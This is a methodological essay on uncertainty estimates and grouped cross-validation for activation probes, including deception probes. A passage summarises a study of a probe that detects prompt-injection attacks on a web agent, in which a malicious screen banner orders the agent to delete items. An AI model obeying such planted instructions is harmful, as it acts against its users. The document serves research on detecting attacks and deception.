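A hierarchical bootstrap adds a second stage, in which researchers also draw rows at random within each scenario they have drawn. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, compared the bootstrap with and without this stage in simulations. The simulated population contained 2,000 people with 60 texts each. A classifier was right 90% of the time on average, but its accuracy varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.1. Anglin repeatedly drew samples of 5 to 50 people and checked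 how often a 95% interval contained the true accuracy.

With about 30 texts per person, a standard interval that treated texts as independent contained the true value only about 65% of the time. With 20 people, cluster bootstrap intervals contained it 91.7% of the time and hierarchical bootstrap intervals 94.7%. Both methods added an invented person with one correctly and one incorrectly classified text, to keep intervals from becoming too narrow when accuracy is near 100%. Without this adjustment, cluster bootstrap intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time with fewer than 20 people.

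With about three texts per person, intervals from the adjusted cluster bootstrap had close to 95% coverage, while those from the hierarchical version were too wide. Anglin therefore recommends the cluster version when there are only a few texts per person and the hierarchical version when there are more, at least for measures without a suitable formula.

That advice may not apply with hundreds of tokens per scenario. Each scenario's average score already contains some token noise, and resampling tokens adds it a second time. With 30 texts and an intraclass correlation of 0.11, this increases the variance by about a fifth, which probably offsets other errors that make the interval too narrow. With 250 tokens and a correlation of 0.1, the increase is only about 3%, so the two bootstraps should give almost the same interval. With 20 scenarios, both intervals may be too narrow.

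### Shuffling labels between scenarios

A permutation test estimates how large a difference would arise if the labels were unrelated to the scores. Researchers repeatedly shuffle the labels, recompute the difference, and count how often it is at least as large as the observed difference. Each shuffle must give all rows of a scenario the same label, because the researchers originally assigned labels to whole scenarios.

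There are 20 ways to label three of six scenarios deceptive. In the example, four of these give a difference of at least 0.3 in either direction, so the p-value is 4/20 = 0.20. Shuffling the 24 rows separately allows 2,704,156 arrangements, of which 6,022 are as extreme, and gives a p-value of 0.0022. Most of these arrangements split scenarios between the two labels, which could never have happened in the study. The results for the example are:

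| Test | Independent units | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test on rows | 24 rows | 0.082 | 0.0013 |
| Shuffling rows | 24 rows | – | 0.0022 |
| t-test on scenario means | 6 scenarios | 0.163 | 0.14 |
| Clustered standard error, normal distribution | 6 scenarios | 0.133 | 0.024 |
| Clustered standard error, t-distribution | 6 scenarios | 0.133 | 0.088 |
| Shuffling scenarios | 6 scenarios | – | 0.20 |

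With three scenarios per group, the permutation test can't give a two-sided p-value below 2/20 = 0.10, however large the difference. With 20 per group, there are about 138 billion arrangements, so researchers use a random sample of them. If b out of B random shuffles are at least as extreme as the real data, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

For paired scenarios, such as a deceptive and an honest version of each situation, researchers compute one difference per pair. If the labels didn't matter, each difference would be equally likely to have the opposite sign, so researchers flip signs at random instead of shuffling labels. Suppose six pairs have differences of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. Of the 64 possible sign patterns, six give an average at least as far from zero as the observed average, so the p-value is 6/64 = 0.094.

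Permutation tests don't require normally distributed scores, but they require that the labels be interchangeable if there is no effect. If researchers assigned labels separately within each template, they should also shuffle within each template. Even if the true means are equal, the test can give a low p-value because the groups differ in other ways, for example when one group has fewer scenarios and much more variable scores.

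### Shuffling attention heads within layers

In the attention-head study, a layer can contain both retrieval heads and other heads, so Bayram shuffled the labels within layers instead of between them.

In LLaMA-2-7B, an ordinary t-test that treated the heads as independent gave a p-value of 0.000007, while the shuffle within layers gave 0.43. Most of the apparent evidence therefore seems to come from which layers contain retrieval heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference of −0.49 standard deviations remained significant (p = 0.0003), as did the difference in OLMo-2-7B.

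LLaMA-3.1-8B had a difference of only 0.07 and a p-value of 0.9998, which Bayram treats as no effect. But a p-value that high is suspicious. It probably means that almost every shuffle produced a larger absolute difference than the real labels did, because the layers containing retrieval heads differ from the rest. If so, the retrieval heads may have unusually low values for their layers. A separate correlation that adjusts for layer is −0.15, which is consistent with this. When shuffled differences don't centre on zero, a two-sided test should measure how far the observed difference is from their centre.

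For scenarios that contain both labels, shuffling token labels within each reply would be the direct equivalent, but it would usually give p-values that are too low, because neighbouring tokens resemble each other and deceptive tokens come in runs. Flipping the sign of one difference per scenario avoids this problem.

### Mixed models and crossed factors

A mixed model estimates the effect of the label together with the variation between scenarios. The simplest version is

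score = intercept + effect × deceptive + scenario offset + token noise

where "deceptive" is 1 or 0. The scenario offset is a random intercept, meaning that the model treats the offsets as random draws from a normal distribution and estimates their variance. When all scenarios have the same number of rows, as in the example, this gives the same standard error as the scenario means, 0.163. The p-value is also 0.14 if the software uses four degrees of freedom. Software that assumes a normal distribution instead would report 0.066.

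If scenarios contain both labels, the effect may differ between them. Researchers can allow for this with a random slope, which gives each scenario its own effect:

score = intercept + (effect + scenario's deviation from it) × deceptive + scenario offset + token noise

Simulations by Aarts and colleagues showed that omitting the slope can be worse than ignoring the clusters. In the running example, researchers can't estimate a slope because each scenario has only one label.

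Mixed models are most useful when rows belong to two kinds of cluster at once. Suppose researchers run all 40 scenarios with each of five personas, such as a polite assistant and a blunt one. Scenarios and personas are then crossed, because every scenario occurs with every persona. If each factor contributes a variance of 0.05 to the scores, the variance of the overall mean from these two sources is

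0.05/40 + 0.05/5 = 0.011

which gives a standard error of 0.106. Clustering by scenario alone would miss the second term and give about 0.035. Writing more scenarios doesn't reduce the second term either, because there are still only five personas. This matters only if the claim extends to other personas. If it concerns these five, researchers can treat them as fixed.

The psychologist Herbert Clark criticised a similar omission in 1973, calling it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers often treated their participants as a random sample but their words as fixed, then drew conclusions about language in general. If an experiment measures how quickly people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, for example, almost any difference between the two sets becomes significant with enough participants, even if nouns and verbs in general don't differ on average. Sampling 100 replies to each of 40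 prompts has the same limitation.

Mixed models rely on more assumptions than the other methods. A random intercept implies that any two tokens from the same scenario are equally correlated. This assumption does little harm when each scenario has one label and all replies are equally long, but it can distort comparisons within scenarios. Five personas are also too few for a good estimate of how much personas vary. If the software estimates the variance between scenarios as zero, which can happen by chance in a small study, the standard error reverts to the naive one.

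### An AUROC of 0.998 on 20 trajectories

All these calculations treat some choices as fixed, so an interval can be narrow even when those choices strongly affect the result. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) studies a probe for detecting attacks on an AI agent that uses websites. The agent runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads text and images. In the attack, a banner on the screen contains a malicious instruction, such as an order to delete the selected items. The data come from 80 recorded tasks, or trajectories, of 3 to 24 steps. In the attacked version of each trajectory, the banner appears at one step.

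The probe was trained on 48 trajectories, validated on 12, and tested on the remaining 20, which contained 20 attacked steps and 202 clean ones. Its AUROC was 0.998, with a 95% interval from 0.991 to 1.000, computed from 1,000 resamples of the 20 test trajectories, each kept with all its steps.

This interval describes how the trained probe would perform on other trajectories of the same kind. Li and colleagues note that it leaves out variation from retraining the probe, choosing another split or using other attack templates. They also caution that some intervals in the study run from 1.000 to 1.000 only because no resample contained an error.

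The other studies hold different things fixed:

| Study | Uncertainty covered | Uncertainty left out |
|---|---|---|
| *Adding Error Bars to Evals* | new passages or problems | retraining the language model, changing the instructions |
| Anglin | new people and their texts | retraining the classifier |
| Bayram | which heads within a layer have the retrieval label | retraining the language model |
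| Li and colleagues | new trajectories with the same attack templates | retraining the probe, choosing the layers, choosing the templates |

An uncertainty estimate needs to include retraining if the claim is that a method produces good probes, but may not need to if a team plans to deploy one finished probe. To include it, researchers can resample the scenarios with replacement, train a new probe on those drawn, and test it on those not drawn. They shouldn't split the data after resampling, because copies of one scenario could end up in both training and test data. In a study of 40 scenarios, each resample leaves out about 15, so each new probe is trained on only about 25 different scenarios and will tend to score somewhat lower than a probe trained on all 40.

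Choosing a layer by its test score adds another source of error. If ten layers gave independent, uninformative scores for 20 deceptive and 20 honest scenarios, the best layer would average an AUROC of about 0.64. A one-sided test at the 5% level, applied only to that layer, would find a significant result 40% of the time. Real layers are correlated, so the inflation is usually smaller. To account for the selection, researchers can select the best layer again in every shuffle and compare the real maximum with the shuffled maxima. They can also choose the layer on separate scenarios. Li and colleagues combined six layers in one probe instead of picking the best, but their interval doesn't measure how much the AUROC depends on which six they used.

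The attack templates matter more in this study, which used five banner texts in three screen positions, for 15 combinations. When the researchers left out one combination at a time and tested on it, the average AUROC was 0.992, but the lowest was 0.879, well below the interval. Some of that spread is probably chance, because few trajectories use each combination. New wording could still be harder, since the text of each held-out combination also appeared in training at other positions. To support claims about new templates, a study should resample or hold out whole templates, which requires more than five of them.

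The interval also doesn't explain why the probe succeeds. When Li and colleagues replaced the malicious text with scrambled characters, the probe separated the scrambled banners from clean steps equally well, with an AUROC of 0.998. The AUROC for malicious against scrambled banners was 0.489, with an interval from 0.327 to 0.647. This estimate is too imprecise to show that the probe scores the two identically, but it gives no evidence that the probe detects malicious content. Harmless instructions scored somewhat lower than malicious ones (AUROC 0.718), so the probe may respond partly to meaning, but that comparison used only five harmless sentences.

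## How a random split lets a probe recognise scenarios

When researchers split the running example's rows at random into five folds, the about 200 car-dealership tokens in the training data have the same scenario offset as the 50 in the test data. The probe learns to associate this offset with the label "deceptive" and can then label the test tokens by recognising it. This would work just as well if the researchers had labelled each scenario at random.

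*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If researchers measure each person ten times and split the 40 records at random, a classifier can diagnose every test record correctly by memorising the four speeds, but this doesn't help it diagnose a fifth person. The classifier has to be flexible to do this, because the healthy and ill speeds alternate. Even a linear probe is flexible enough when each activation has 4,096 numbers, because it can then separate 40 points under practically any labelling.

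### Deriving the leaked score

How much a random split inflates the score can be calculated for the simplest probe, the difference between the class means. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The labels are random, with 20 deceptive and 20 honest scenarios, so there is no real signal.
- Each of the d numbers in an activation has a variance of 1. A share ρ = 0.1, the intraclass correlation (ICC), comes from scenario offsets, and the rest is token noise.
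- Offsets and noise are normally distributed and independent across scenarios, tokens and dimensions.

Let u₁ be the offset of scenario 1, which happens to have the label "deceptive". The probe direction w is the mean of the deceptive training activations minus the mean of the honest ones. Each deceptive scenario adds a twentieth of its offset to w, and each honest scenario subtracts a twentieth. A test token from scenario 1 has the activation u₁ + noise, so its score w · (u₁ + noise) includes

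(u₁/20) · u₁ = ‖u₁‖²/20

The term ‖u₁‖² is a sum of squares, so its parts can't cancel out. With 4,096 dimensions, it averages 4,096 × 0.1, or about 410, which raises the score by about 20.5. For a token from an honest scenario, the same term lowers the score by about 20.5. Everything else in the score averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 6.5, so the two groups of test tokens are more than six standard deviations apart.

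For K scenarios per label and m training tokens per scenario, the result is approximately

AUROC = Φ(√(d/K) × ρ/√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m))

where Φ again gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. With K = 20 and m = 200, the AUROC is above 0.9999 for 4,096 dimensions. For 100 dimensions it is 0.76.

Under a grouped split, w contains nothing from the test scenarios, so the squared term disappears. The AUROC then averages 0.5, although in a single small study it can be well above or below that.

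Averaging the test tokens doesn't fix a row-level split. In the 100-dimensional case, averaging each scenario's 50 test tokens removes most of the token noise but keeps the scenario's offset, so the AUROC rises from 0.76 to about 0.98.

### Effective dimensions and the number of scenarios

Real activations don't use all their dimensions equally. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along an activation's main directions, and offsets make up the same share of each, the formula still holds with d replaced by the effective number of dimensions:

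effective d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

This number can be far below 4,096. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, measured a similar quantity, the effective rank, in models fine-tuned on correct or incorrect answers. It was between 60 and 260 in two Gemma-2 models, but close to 1 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the running example, 60 to 260 effective dimensions would give leaked AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.87, and a single dimension would give 0.53. But a low effective rank does little to reduce leakage in practice, because logistic regression can also use directions with very little variance, which a difference of means mostly ignores.

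More scenarios reduce the leak, because each contributes a smaller share of w. With an ICC of 0.1 and 200 training tokens per scenario, the formula gives:

| Scenarios | AUROC from leakage, 4,096 equal dimensions | AUROC from leakage, 100 effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| 4,000 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

These are model calculations, and correlated tokens or a different probe would change them. The same pattern appears in a simulation by Saeb and colleagues, who generated records of ten measurements each for 4 to 32 simulated people, some of them patients and some healthy. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, and compared the estimated errors with the errors on ten new people. Splitting by person gave estimates close to the error on new people, while splitting by record underestimated it, most severely when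 there were few people.

### Shuffling labels while keeping the leak

Researchers can measure the leak in their own data without any of these assumptions. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) did so in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*. They shuffled the diagnoses between people, giving all of a person's recordings the same new label, and then split the recordings at random. The shuffled labels carry no information about disease, so an AUROC consistently above 0.5 must come from the classifier recognising people.

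They applied this test to smartphone recordings from a study of Parkinson's disease. For voice recordings from 22 people, the AUROCs with shuffled labels centred on 0.95. The AUROC with the real labels fell in the middle of the shuffled values, so it gave no evidence that the classifier had learned anything about the disease. Data from a screen-tapping task also leaked, but there the real AUROC was in the upper tail of the shuffled values, which suggests that the classifier had also learned something about the disease. The leak was smaller in groups of 42 and 240 people. These larger groups also included people with fewer recordings, so the number of people may not be the only reason.

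In an activation study, a researcher can run this test with a few lines of code that shuffle the labels between scenarios, keep the row-level split, and retrain the probe. A result near 0.5 would mean the random split did little harm to that probe on that dataset.

Leakage can occur even when each cluster contains several labels. Saeb and colleagues also used data from 30 people who each performed six activities, such as walking and sitting, so knowing who someone was didn't reveal what they were doing. Even so, with only two people in the data, the classifier's error was 2% when the data were split by record and 27% when it was trained on one person and tested on the other. The classifier had presumably learned how these two people walk and sit. A probe trained on replies that mix deceptive and honest tokens could similarly learn what the lies in one scenario look like.

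### How a score can fall below chance

With contrastive pairs, the same mechanism can lower a score. Suppose the 40 texts describe 20 situations, each in a deceptive and an honest version, and the two versions of a situation have the same offset. The researchers keep each text whole but ignore the pairs when they assign texts to folds. One test fold contains four deceptive and four honest texts, and their eight partners are all in the training data.

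The situation offsets of the 12 complete pairs in the training data cancel out of w, because w adds each offset once and subtracts it once. Each of the other eight situations has one text in the training data and one, with the opposite label, in the test data. The squared term therefore has the wrong sign for every test text. With an ICC of 0.1, 100 effective dimensions and no real signal, the AUROC is about 0.07 and the accuracy about 15%.

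Any real signal works against this effect, and the two can offset each other, giving a score near 0.5 that looks like a failed probe. Keeping both members of a pair in the same fold avoids the problem. Zolfaghari compared correct and incorrect answers to the same questions and, as a check, grouped the answers by question, which lowered AUROC by less than 0.02.

Leaving out one scenario at a time can also produce scores below 0.5, even when the scenarios are unrelated and the grouping is correct. When the researchers leave out a deceptive scenario, 19 deceptive and 20 honest ones remain. A probe that did not use the activations and only output the share of deceptive training rows would give 0.487 to every deceptive test token and 0.513 to every honest one, so its AUROC pooled over all 40 rounds would be 0.

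The effect is much weaker for a probe that compares each token's distance to the two class means. A mean over 19 scenarios is slightly less precise than a mean over 20, so a left-out token is on average slightly further from the mean of its own class. On pure noise, the pooled AUROC is about 0.49 with 100 effective dimensions and 0.45 with 4,096.

In both cases, the pooled AUROC compares scores from differently trained probes. In Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, Gaël Varoquaux objects to pooling test results across folds because it breaks the independence between test and training data. Researchers can instead leave out one deceptive and one honest scenario together and compare their scores from the same probe, which gives an average AUROC of exactly 0.5 on pure noise.

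### A procedure for grouped splits

For the running example, a complete grouped analysis could look like this:

1. **Assign group identifiers.** Give every row the number of its scenario when creating the data. Paraphrases, translations, repeated replies and both members of a contrastive pair get the same number. If the claim extends to new templates, the template is the group.
2. **Search for duplicates.** Look for identical texts after removing differences in capitals and spacing, then for near duplicates that share long word sequences or have very similar text embeddings. Read the closest matches and merge groups that contain the same situation. If A matches B and B matches C, all three become one group.
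3. **Split by group and balance the labels.** Make five folds with four deceptive and four honest scenarios each. scikit-learn's StratifiedGroupKFold does this approximately.
4. **Prepare the data inside the training folds.** Use only the 32 training scenarios to fit the scaling, reduce the number of dimensions or select features, then apply the same transformation to the test scenarios.
5. **Choose settings in an inner loop.** Divide the 32 training scenarios into four grouped folds of eight and use them to choose the layer, the regularisation strength and the way of combining tokens.
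6. **Score the held-out scenarios once.** Retrain on all 32 scenarios with the chosen settings, compute one score for each of the eight test scenarios, and calculate the AUROC within the fold. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for the other folds and average the results.

With ten layers and five regularisation strengths, the inner loop trains 200 probes for each outer fold, so the whole analysis trains 1,005. This usually takes little compute, because researchers only have to record the activations once.

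Some steps in preparing the data do more harm than others when done before the split. Scaling doesn't use the labels, so fitting it on all rows usually leaks little, though Zolfaghari rightly fitted it on the training folds only. Choosing features by their association with the label before the split is far riskier, and the guide to SIAMCAT, a software package for studying microbes, lists it as a common source of leakage. Among 4,096 meaningless dimensions, some will separate 40 scenarios well by chance, and if the selection includes the test scenarios, those dimensions will appear to work on them too.

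Each fold trains a different probe and may choose a different layer, so the procedure evaluates a method of building probes. *Look before you leap* (2015) asks researchers to state whether they are evaluating one trained model or the method that produced it. Researchers who need a single probe for later use can run steps 4 and 5 on all 40 scenarios and retrain. *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) treats the cross-validated error as a cautious estimate of such a final model's error, because the final model is trained on more data than the models in the folds.

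A useful check is to shuffle the labels between scenarios and rerun the entire procedure many times. If the average AUROC is clearly different from 0.5, information is leaking somewhere.

### Holding out folds, scenarios or templates

Researchers can hold out several scenarios at once, a single scenario, or every scenario with the same template. The last row of the table applies if the 40 scenarios come from four templates, each with five deceptive and five honest scenarios:

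| Method | Scenarios in each training set | Outer rounds | AUROC within a fold | Result applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped five-fold | 32 | 5 | possible | new scenarios of the same kind |
| Leave one scenario out | 39 | 40 | impossible, only one label | new scenarios of the same kind |
| Leave one template out | 30 | 4 | possible | new templates |

Roberts and colleagues recommend making every block its own fold where computing time allows, since this leaves the most data for training. Varoquaux advises against leaving out one item at a time, because tiny test sets measure errors poorly, and prefers repeated random splits with 10% to 20% of the data in the test set. In the running example, grouped five-fold cross-validation is the better choice because an AUROC can be computed within each fold and the bias from unequal labels is avoided. Repeating it with different assignments of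 scenarios to folds reduces the influence of any one assignment, but does not increase the sample beyond 40 scenarios.

Leaving templates out of training makes the test harder, but a low score is also harder to interpret, because the probe may have relied on the templates' wording or three templates may have been too few to learn from. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* held out whole types of scenario, partly to keep shared templates and background events from inflating the score. Its dataset is in Chinese and English, and it trained separate probes for each language so that a text and its translation couldn't end up on opposite sides of a split.

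The elk study by Roberts and colleagues suggests a way to find the right level for splitting the data. They used satellite tracking data to model where 43 female elk in Canada chose to live. Performance looked excellent when they split the position records at random, but dropped noticeably when they held out whole animals. Holding out animals with separate home ranges caused no further drop, which suggested that the individual animal was the right group. Activation researchers could likewise hold out paraphrases, then scenarios, then templates, and see where the score stops falling. The training sets should be the same size at each level, or the score may fall just because the probe has less data.

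### Splitting by person or by record

Saeb and colleagues argue that the split should match the intended use. A system that diagnoses new patients needs a split by person, but one that tracks a known patient can train on that patient's earlier records and test on later ones. They reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors for clinical predictions and found that 28 split by record. The median error in those papers was 5.6%, compared with 13% in papers that split by person. The papers addressed different problems, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

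Max Little, who reviewed the paper for the journal, argued in the published exchange that splitting by person can be wrong. If people differ strongly, holding out a person gives the training and test data different distributions, and the classifier may do badly because the training data lack a pattern that only this person shows. Little also denied that clustering implies dependence. In a dataset of patients with Parkinson's disease, each person's measurements had their own distribution, but successive measurements from the same person had an average correlation of only 0.06.

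This last argument doesn't answer the objection to random splits. In the model behind the derivation above, tokens vary independently around their scenario's average, so the serial correlation within a scenario is zero. But the ICC is 0.1, and a row-level split still leaks. The choice of split depends on whether the people or scenarios in the eventual application will be new.

Varoquaux argues that the right split depends on which expected error is being estimated. If a method will be used on new people, its expected error is an average over people, so each person's data must stay on one side of the split. If the method already has data from the person in question, the expected error is conditional on that person, so their data should appear on both sides. Little's argument fits the second case, while a deception probe for new conversations belongs to the first.

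Little has a stronger point about other confounds. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a classifier can detect age instead of disease, and splitting by person won't reveal it. In the running example, if every deceptive scenario involved a sale and no honest one did, the probe could get a perfect score under a grouped split by detecting sales talk.

*Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation predicts long term survival in Gottingen minipigs* (2021) recommends reporting both splits, since one overestimates performance and the other underestimates it. Both numbers can be informative, but the true performance needn't be halfway between them. In the derivation with 4,096 dimensions, the random split gives 1.0 and the grouped split gives 0.5, which is correct. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found signs that their classifiers learned too little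 when they split by person. They expect more participants to fix this, but concluded that it couldn't by itself explain the gap between the two splits.

### The dispute over maps

Ecologists have debated a similar problem in mapping. They measure, for example, the amount of wood in a forest at a few hundred places, then train a model to predict it everywhere else. Nearby places resemble each other, so Roberts and colleagues recommend holding out whole blocks of land. In their simulations, random splits underestimated the error, and blocked splits gave estimates closer to the truth. They also warn that holding out blocks can remove entire climates from the training data, which makes the test harder than the intended use. They consider random splits fair for predictions about the same places or groups as the training data.

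In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) tested random and spatial cross-validation on a biomass map of part of the Amazon basin. They treated the map as the truth, drew 500 sample points, trained a model, and compared the estimated error with the actual error over the whole area. They did this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns. When the points were spread over the area, random cross-validation was almost unbiased, and the two spatial methods overestimated the error. When the points were clustered, random cross-validation underestimated the error, and the spatial methods still overestimated it.

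Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, repeated the simulation with two more sampling patterns. They recommend measuring how far each place on the map is from its nearest training point, then choosing folds so that test points are about as far from their nearest training points. This gave reliable estimates for every pattern except one, in which the model had to predict a region with no training points and even the spatial methods underestimated the error.

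A study with 40 scenarios resembles the clustered samples, with 250 points in each of 40 small areas. If the probe will be used on new conversations, the test tokens shouldn't come from conversations in the training data. The criticism by Wadoux and colleagues applies when the probe will be used on the same conversations it was trained on, for example when a company labels the first half of each conversation and uses the probe on the second half. Training on early tokens and testing on later ones from the same conversations would then be appropriate.

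Wadoux and colleagues prefer to avoid the choice by drawing a fresh random sample of test locations from the whole map. For a deception probe, the equivalent is to sample real conversations at random from the service it will monitor and have people label them. The failure in the unsampled region also applies here, because scenarios written by one research team are likely to resemble each other more than they resemble real conversations. If they do, even a correctly grouped split will give too high a score.

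## What happened to probe scores when the split was changed

Few studies of language models report a probe's score under both a row-level and a grouped split. Five papers from 2026 report both scores, or at least describe the difference. Splitting rows at random raised the AUROC by as much as 0.22 in one paper, lowered accuracy to far below chance in another, and made almost no difference in the other three.

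### Large changes

ScientistQA asks a language model which of two scientists fits a description. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a model's internals whether its answer was correct. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main comparison covers 1,077 questions about facts the model is known to have learned. They fall into 335 groups of questions about the same person, with about three questions per group on average.

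The paper compares two kinds of classifier. The hidden-state classifier is a small neural network that reads a full activation from a middle layer. The perturbation method neutralises two-word pieces of the prompt one at a time and measures how the model's preference between the two candidates shifts. It then deletes the most influential piece and repeats the process. A logistic regression receives 127 numbers, of which 47 describe these shifts and 80 are compressed from activations. The AUROCs were:

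| Model and questions | Hidden state, grouped | Hidden state, random | Perturbation, grouped | Perturbation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, known facts | 0.765 | 0.904 | 0.908 | 0.917 |
| Llama, all questions | 0.626 | 0.808 | 0.794 | 0.819 |
| Mistral, known facts | 0.681 | 0.867 | 0.824 | 0.846 |
| Mistral, all questions | 0.585 | 0.788 | 0.739 | 0.789 |
| Qwen, known facts | 0.713 | 0.863 | 0.861 | 0.887 |
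| Qwen, all questions | 0.565 | 0.783 | 0.720 | 0.768 |

Compared with splitting the data by person, splitting it at random raised the hidden-state classifier's AUROC by 0.14 to 0.22, but the perturbation method's by only 0.01 to 0.05. The perturbation method scored higher in all six comparisons when the data was split by person. With a random split, the hidden-state classifier scored higher in two of them and came within 0.001 in a third.

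Some of these numbers are uncertain. In the text, Tong and colleagues give the grouped score for Llama on known facts as 0.730 instead of 0.765, which would make the gap 0.174 instead of 0.139. The lower score matches their main results, where they describe the classifier as a linear probe, so the text may compare two different classifiers. They also say they did not complete the comparison for Mistral and Qwen, although the table has values for both. The gap of about 0.14 for Llama is therefore the safest figure.

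The evaluation procedure changed along with the split. The grouped scores come from repeated five-fold cross-validation, and the random scores come from separate splits that hold out 20% of the questions. This difference in procedure probably explains little of the gap. The hidden-state classifier trains on 70% of the questions with a random split, and five-fold cross-validation normally allows at least as many. The perturbation method's scores barely changed after a similar change of procedure.

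A random split can also lower a score. NQ-Swap is a dataset of questions with passages. Each example has two versions, one with a passage containing a false answer that conflicts with what the model has learned, and one without the conflict. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained logistic regression probes to tell the versions apart, using 852 activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At layer 8, accuracy was 0.244 when the activations were split at random and 0.56 when both versions of an example were kept on the same side of the split.

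As described earlier for contrastive pairs, a probe that recognises an example gives it the opposite of its correct label. Reversing every prediction would have given an accuracy of 0.756. The probe had evidently learned to recognise individual examples quite well at a layer with hardly any usable information about conflict.

### Negligible changes

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested whether activations show that an earlier step in a calculation is wrong. They generated 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps from 12 templates. For each problem they wrote a correct version and one to three versions with a wrong intermediate result, such as a number ten times too large. This gave 1,400 texts, an average of 2.8 per problem. Their probe was a logistic regression on a full activation, either from the last token or averaged over the text.

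Probe AUROCs ranged from 0.991 to 0.997 when versions of the same problem were split across folds, and from 0.992 to 0.998 when each problem was confined to one fold. No model's score changed by more than 0.003, and confining each problem to one fold gave the higher score in four of five cases. Two of the five cases are Qwen3-4B with and without extended reasoning, which share weights and have identical scores, so the results come from four models.

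*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* had a harder task, and grouping changed accuracy by at most two percentage points. The researchers inserted an error into a model's written reasoning, made the model continue, and used probes to predict whether it would ignore, correct or follow the error. The dataset has 21,238 continuations of 7,691 questions, again about 2.8 per question. The researchers joined activations from three token positions into 10,752 numbers and compressed these to 128. Accuracy on the three-way task was 75.0%.

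In the dishonesty study, grouping removed a leak, but the probes' AUROC stayed close to 1.0. Zolfaghari fine-tuned one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong answers, then trained probes to tell the two copies' activations apart. As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies on random data unrelated to honesty. A probe trained to tell these two apart also had an AUROC close to 1.0, though the difference it detected should have had nothing to do with honesty.

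Some activations were identical or nearly so, probably because averaging over short or formulaic answers gives almost the same result each time. When such duplicates land in different folds, a probe can label a test activation by matching it to its copy in the training data. Zolfaghari put all copies of an activation in the same fold to prevent this, but the control AUROC was still 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. Fine-tuning on any data apparently leaves a trace that a probe can detect, and this trace was strong enough to produce the high score without duplicates split across folds.

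### Rows, labels, inputs and signal

The studies differ in several ways that could explain why the split mattered in some and not in others:

| Study | Rows per group | Labels within a group | Input to the probe | Random score minus grouped score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, hidden state, Llama | 3.2 | may differ | full activation | +0.139 AUROC |
| Tong and colleagues, perturbation, Llama | 3.2 | may differ | 127 numbers | +0.009 AUROC |
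| Yen, layer 8 | 2 | always opposite | full activation | −0.316 accuracy |
| Goel and colleagues | 2.8 | always both | full activation | −0.003 to +0.003 AUROC |
| *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* | 2.8 | may differ | 128 numbers | at most 0.02 accuracy either way |
| Zolfaghari, grouped by question | 2 | always both | full activation | up to +0.019 AUROC |

**Rows per group.** All of these studies have two or three rows per group, so group size can't explain why their results differ. It could matter in a study with 250 tokens per scenario. The formula for the leaked score suggests that the effect of group size depends on the intraclass correlation (ICC). With 20 scenarios per label, 100 effective dimensions and an ICC of 0.1, reducing the training rows per scenario from 200 to 2 lowers the leaked AUROC from 0.76 to 0.62. With an ICC of 0.5, the AUROC only falls from 0.94 to 0.90. Two questions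 about one scientist probably have much more in common than two random tokens, so a few rows per scientist are enough to cause leakage.

If every group contains equal numbers of both labels, recognising the group doesn't reveal the label. This balance keeps group recognition from inflating scores in the arithmetic study, although pairs can lower a score, as they did in NQ-Swap. In ScientistQA, questions about the same person can have different labels, because the model may answer one correctly and another incorrectly. Tong and colleagues don't report how often this happens. If a model gets most questions about an obscure scientist wrong, recognising that scientist helps a classifier predict other errors about them.

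In a well-known case from brain research, every group had a single label. For *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification* (2017), Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues measured electrical brain activity (EEG) in six people as they looked at 2,000 photographs from 40 categories. A classifier identified the category from the EEG recording about 83% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. But each person saw all 50 photographs of a category in one block, and each block supplied both training and test data. EEG signals drift over time, so recordings from the same block resemble each other whatever is on the screen.

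*The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments* (Ren Li, Johansen and colleagues, 2021) reports that accuracy fell to about chance on new recordings with the categories mixed in random order. Because the researchers changed the experiment itself, the cause is clearer than in the language model studies. They could not have used a grouped split on one person's original recordings, because holding out a block would have removed its whole category from the training data. The running example also has one label per scenario, but the researchers can hold some scenarios out because there are 20 for each label.

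Tong and colleagues come closest to isolating a cause, because both of their methods use the same questions, people and language models. The gap between 0.139 and 0.009 must therefore come mainly from the methods, but these differ in several ways. The hidden-state classifier is a neural network with thousands of inputs. The perturbation method uses a strongly regularised logistic regression, and its 127 inputs measure different things from the classifier's.

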